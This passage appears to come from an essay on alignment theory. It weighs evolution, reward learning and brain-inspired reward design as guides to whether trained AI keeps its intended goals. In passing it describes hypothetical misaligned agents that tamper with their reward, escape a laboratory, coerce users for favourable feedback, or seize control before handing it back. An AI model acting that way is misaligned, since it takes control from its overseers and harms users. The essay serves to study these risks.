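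Sotala's main argument in reply is that people still want what selection made them want. Sotala notes that people limited their families long before modern contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. On this view, evolution gave people many desires and a way of weighing them against each other, and modern families are small because weighing those desires in the same way leads to different choices in modern conditions.

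This may well be true, but it only partly answers the pessimists. A developer cares about results, and a desire can stay the same while its results change. In the discussion that followed, Sotala accepted that an AI trained towards a goal in one setting may not keep to it in another, but rejected the stronger claim that its behaviour will probably become unrecognisable.

The human case is little help in judging how far an AI would stray from its designer's objective. Yudkowsky points out that someone who knew only what our ancestors needed to eat could not have predicted that people would love ice cream rather than raw bear fat with honey and salt. That person could still have predicted a liking for something fatty and sweet, so the direction of the departure was predictable even though the details were not.

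Other critics deny that humans departed from fitness at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, which makes our species an enormous success. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* goes further and treats selection as favouring whatever tends to exist. Both standards are too weak for judging whether an AI is aligned, because an AI that spread everywhere would meet them even if it didn't do what its developers intended.

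### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner questions a different assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), namely that an agent trained with a reward will want the reward. Turner's argument has four steps:

1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Those thoughts are usually about things in the world. Someone enjoying a pizza was thinking about friends, the shop and the slice, and seldom about reward.
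3. The agent therefore comes to value pizza and friends more than reward.
4. An agent with such values will avoid seizing control of its own reward, because doing so would replace those values.

Turner uses evolution to show that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it, as the pessimists also argue. Unlike them, Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and instead consider which thoughts their training strengthens.

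The mouse in the maze fits this account. Training strengthened moves towards the upper right, and the mouse kept making them. This was a failure relative to the intended goal, but someone who had looked at which moves training reinforced could have predicted it.

One answer to Turner is that the argument covers only learning methods that make rewarded actions more likely. A planner that searches for the action with the most reward, like the one in the corridor example, is built to aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

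Another answer is that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a model that tampers with its reward signal for its own sake. In the 2026 experiments on o3, later versions sided more with the grader, which supports his change of view. The experiments do not test his prediction, because adopting a grader's preferred style of quotation marks is very different from tampering with a reward signal.

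### Learning within a lifetime

*Two notions of a goal* separates the states that an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it through feedback. It notes that people are born with very few aims of the first kind, such as suckling, and learn the rest. This favours the comparison between AI training and a single human life, which is also the basis of a reply by Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope's argument is this:

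1. Animals learn a great deal in their lives, but death erases it and only their genes pass on.
2. Evolution could therefore shape people's inborn rewards and ways of learning, but could not directly adjust what they learned.
3. Human abilities took off when culture began to preserve learning across generations.
4. AI training adjusts what a model has learned directly, and developers already keep the results.
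5. The cause of the human take-off is therefore missing from AI training, and the take-off is no evidence that AI will have one.

Pope says that to recreate the human situation, a developer would have to build into the AI a learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimising power than the outer training process, and let it run without supervision.

The argument depends on the claim that AI has no counterpart to the arrival of culture. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if we understand what caused the human take-off, and if that cause does not apply to AI, then evolution has no place in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. Critics dispute the second condition, because AI systems that improve AI research or seek out new training data might build up knowledge much as human culture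 did. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope rejects the use of the human take-off as evidence and also rejects attempts to keep evolution as an analogy for other aspects of AI.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning on their own. An AI that could learn in this way would keep changing without developers checking each step. Pope's reply is strongest for models that learn only while developers are training them. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be more autonomous and is mostly pessimistic.

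Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, suggests that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders can see what they are getting and change course. He thinks that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness, people would plausibly have stayed friendly until they were far more capable than they are now. Breeders, like AI developers, are trying to get a particular result, whereas natural selection has no goal. But breeding for friendliness works only as long as the breeders can tell real friendliness from a good imitation.

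### Rewards that respond to thoughts

If a lifetime is the right comparison, the inborn human reward function becomes interesting as a design. Byrnes builds a constructive argument on it:

1. The human brain learns by reinforcement, in a broad sense, from inborn rewards such as relief from pain and eating when hungry.
2. Most people come to care about others and to follow norms, at least some of the time, even when nobody would catch them breaking those norms.
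3. Inborn social rewards are a large part of the reason.
4. Some reward functions therefore produce capable agents that are not ruthless.
5. Developers may be able to find out how these rewards work and build something similar.

Like the pessimists, Byrnes uses humans as a single example, which is enough to show that something is possible. The argument depends most on its third step, because upbringing, laws and the need to live among equals also restrain people. Byrnes acknowledges that whatever makes people nice to their friends and family works differently in some people, and has studied certain personality disorders for clues to how it works. The example also comes from agents with human abilities, so it is weak evidence about an agent that no one could restrain.

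Byrnes distinguishes between two kinds of reward function. A "behaviourist" one depends only on what the agent does and what happens as a result. It cannot distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a theft is worth 10 to an agent, the penalty is 100, and d is the chance of detection. The expected reward is

10 − 100d

which is positive once the agent can get d below 10%. A more skilful agent therefore has more reason to steal. A reward function of the other kind also depends on what the agent is thinking. If the agent lost a further 30 whenever it understood that it was stealing, theft would never pay, however small d became.

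Byrnes thinks that human compassion works in this second way. Genes can build a crude detector for faces and voices, but they cannot build one for a distant friend in trouble. In Byrnes's hypothesis, the brain gets around this in three stages:

- When a person is present, the crude detector trains a predictor, which learns what thoughts about people look like.
- When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but keeps responding to thoughts.
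- Thinking of an absent friend's suffering therefore still feels bad.

If the predictor kept learning when nobody was there, it would soon learn to ignore absent friends, and people could then harm them without penalty. This is still a sketch of how the brain might work, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data.

Even if an agent's thoughts can be read, it may not want what its reward function rewards. Byrnes's example is someone who refuses to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would produce a large reward, but the person's value function gives a low estimate for taking it, and they act on that estimate. Some people with addictions even take medicines that reduce the reward from the drug, such as naltrexone for opioids, in effect editing their reward function to agree with their values.

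Most of us admire this goal misgeneralisation because we see it from the agent's side. A programmer who wrote a reward function would be alarmed by an agent that rewrote it. The reward function can correct the agent's estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent planned to escape from the laboratory. Byrnes thinks more training does not simply solve the problem, because an agent whose desires fit the reward too closely will exploit every error in it.

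### Letting users tune the reward

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that users could help correct an agent's reward over time. They expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with measurements such as exam marks or heart rate as rewards. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward, and the user's feedback on how satisfied they are would gradually adjust the network.

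Here the user's feedback is the outer loop. If the agent pushed the user to exhaustion to raise the number of steps, the user would complain and steps would count for less.

Byrnes objects that tuning helps only if at least one of the available rewards is safe. If 100 adjustable numbers define the reward and every setting makes a powerful agent behave dangerously, the designer has "a 100-dimensional snake pit", however clever the method for choosing among settings. Byrnes expects this outcome because almost all rewards researchers now use depend only on behaviour. A capable enough agent could also get good feedback by force, for example by kidnapping users' families.

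The objection is much stronger for powerful agents than for a fitness coach, whose mistakes a user can notice and correct in time. Silver and Sutton's outer loop is also easier to corrupt than the count of wins in capture the flag, because it relies on a person's opinion, which the agent can influence. Byrnes agrees that designers will need trial and error to set the strength of each reward, since people with almost any drive set to an extreme suffer. But Byrnes wants researchers to first find a set of rewards that includes some good ones.

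### Freedom to choose the means

A distal reward leaves the agent free to choose its means, and a capable agent will find means that its designer never considered. For most of history, people feared death and cared about others but could not eradicate a disease. In the twentieth century, the same motives led them to organise vaccination across the world and eliminate smallpox. Nobody could have predicted this from how people had behaved before. A designer would welcome that result, but an agent with the same freedom could also choose harmful means, such as kidnapping a user's family.

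A proximal reward restricts the means an agent can use, but the agent may obtain the rewarded event without the benefit that made it worth rewarding. Rewards for thoughts are especially vulnerable to this because the agent can receive them before doing anything. According to Byrnes, people find it rewarding when someone they admire approves of them, and they get a weaker version of that reward by imagining the approval. Byrnes would not be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. The habit can help people keep to their friends' standards when they are alone, but it can also reward them for an achievement they have only imagined.

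Byrnes has sketched an agent that combines a distal goal with a limit on means. It makes paperclips, and it scores each plan on whether there will be many paperclips in the end and on whether humans will remain in control. The second score has to cover the whole plan, because a score for only the final result would let the agent seize control, make its paperclips and then hand control back. The agent can still invent new ways to make paperclips, but it has to recognise a loss of human control in plans unlike any it has met before. If it learned that concept from a narrow range of examples, it could make the same kind of mistake as the mouse that ran to the corner.
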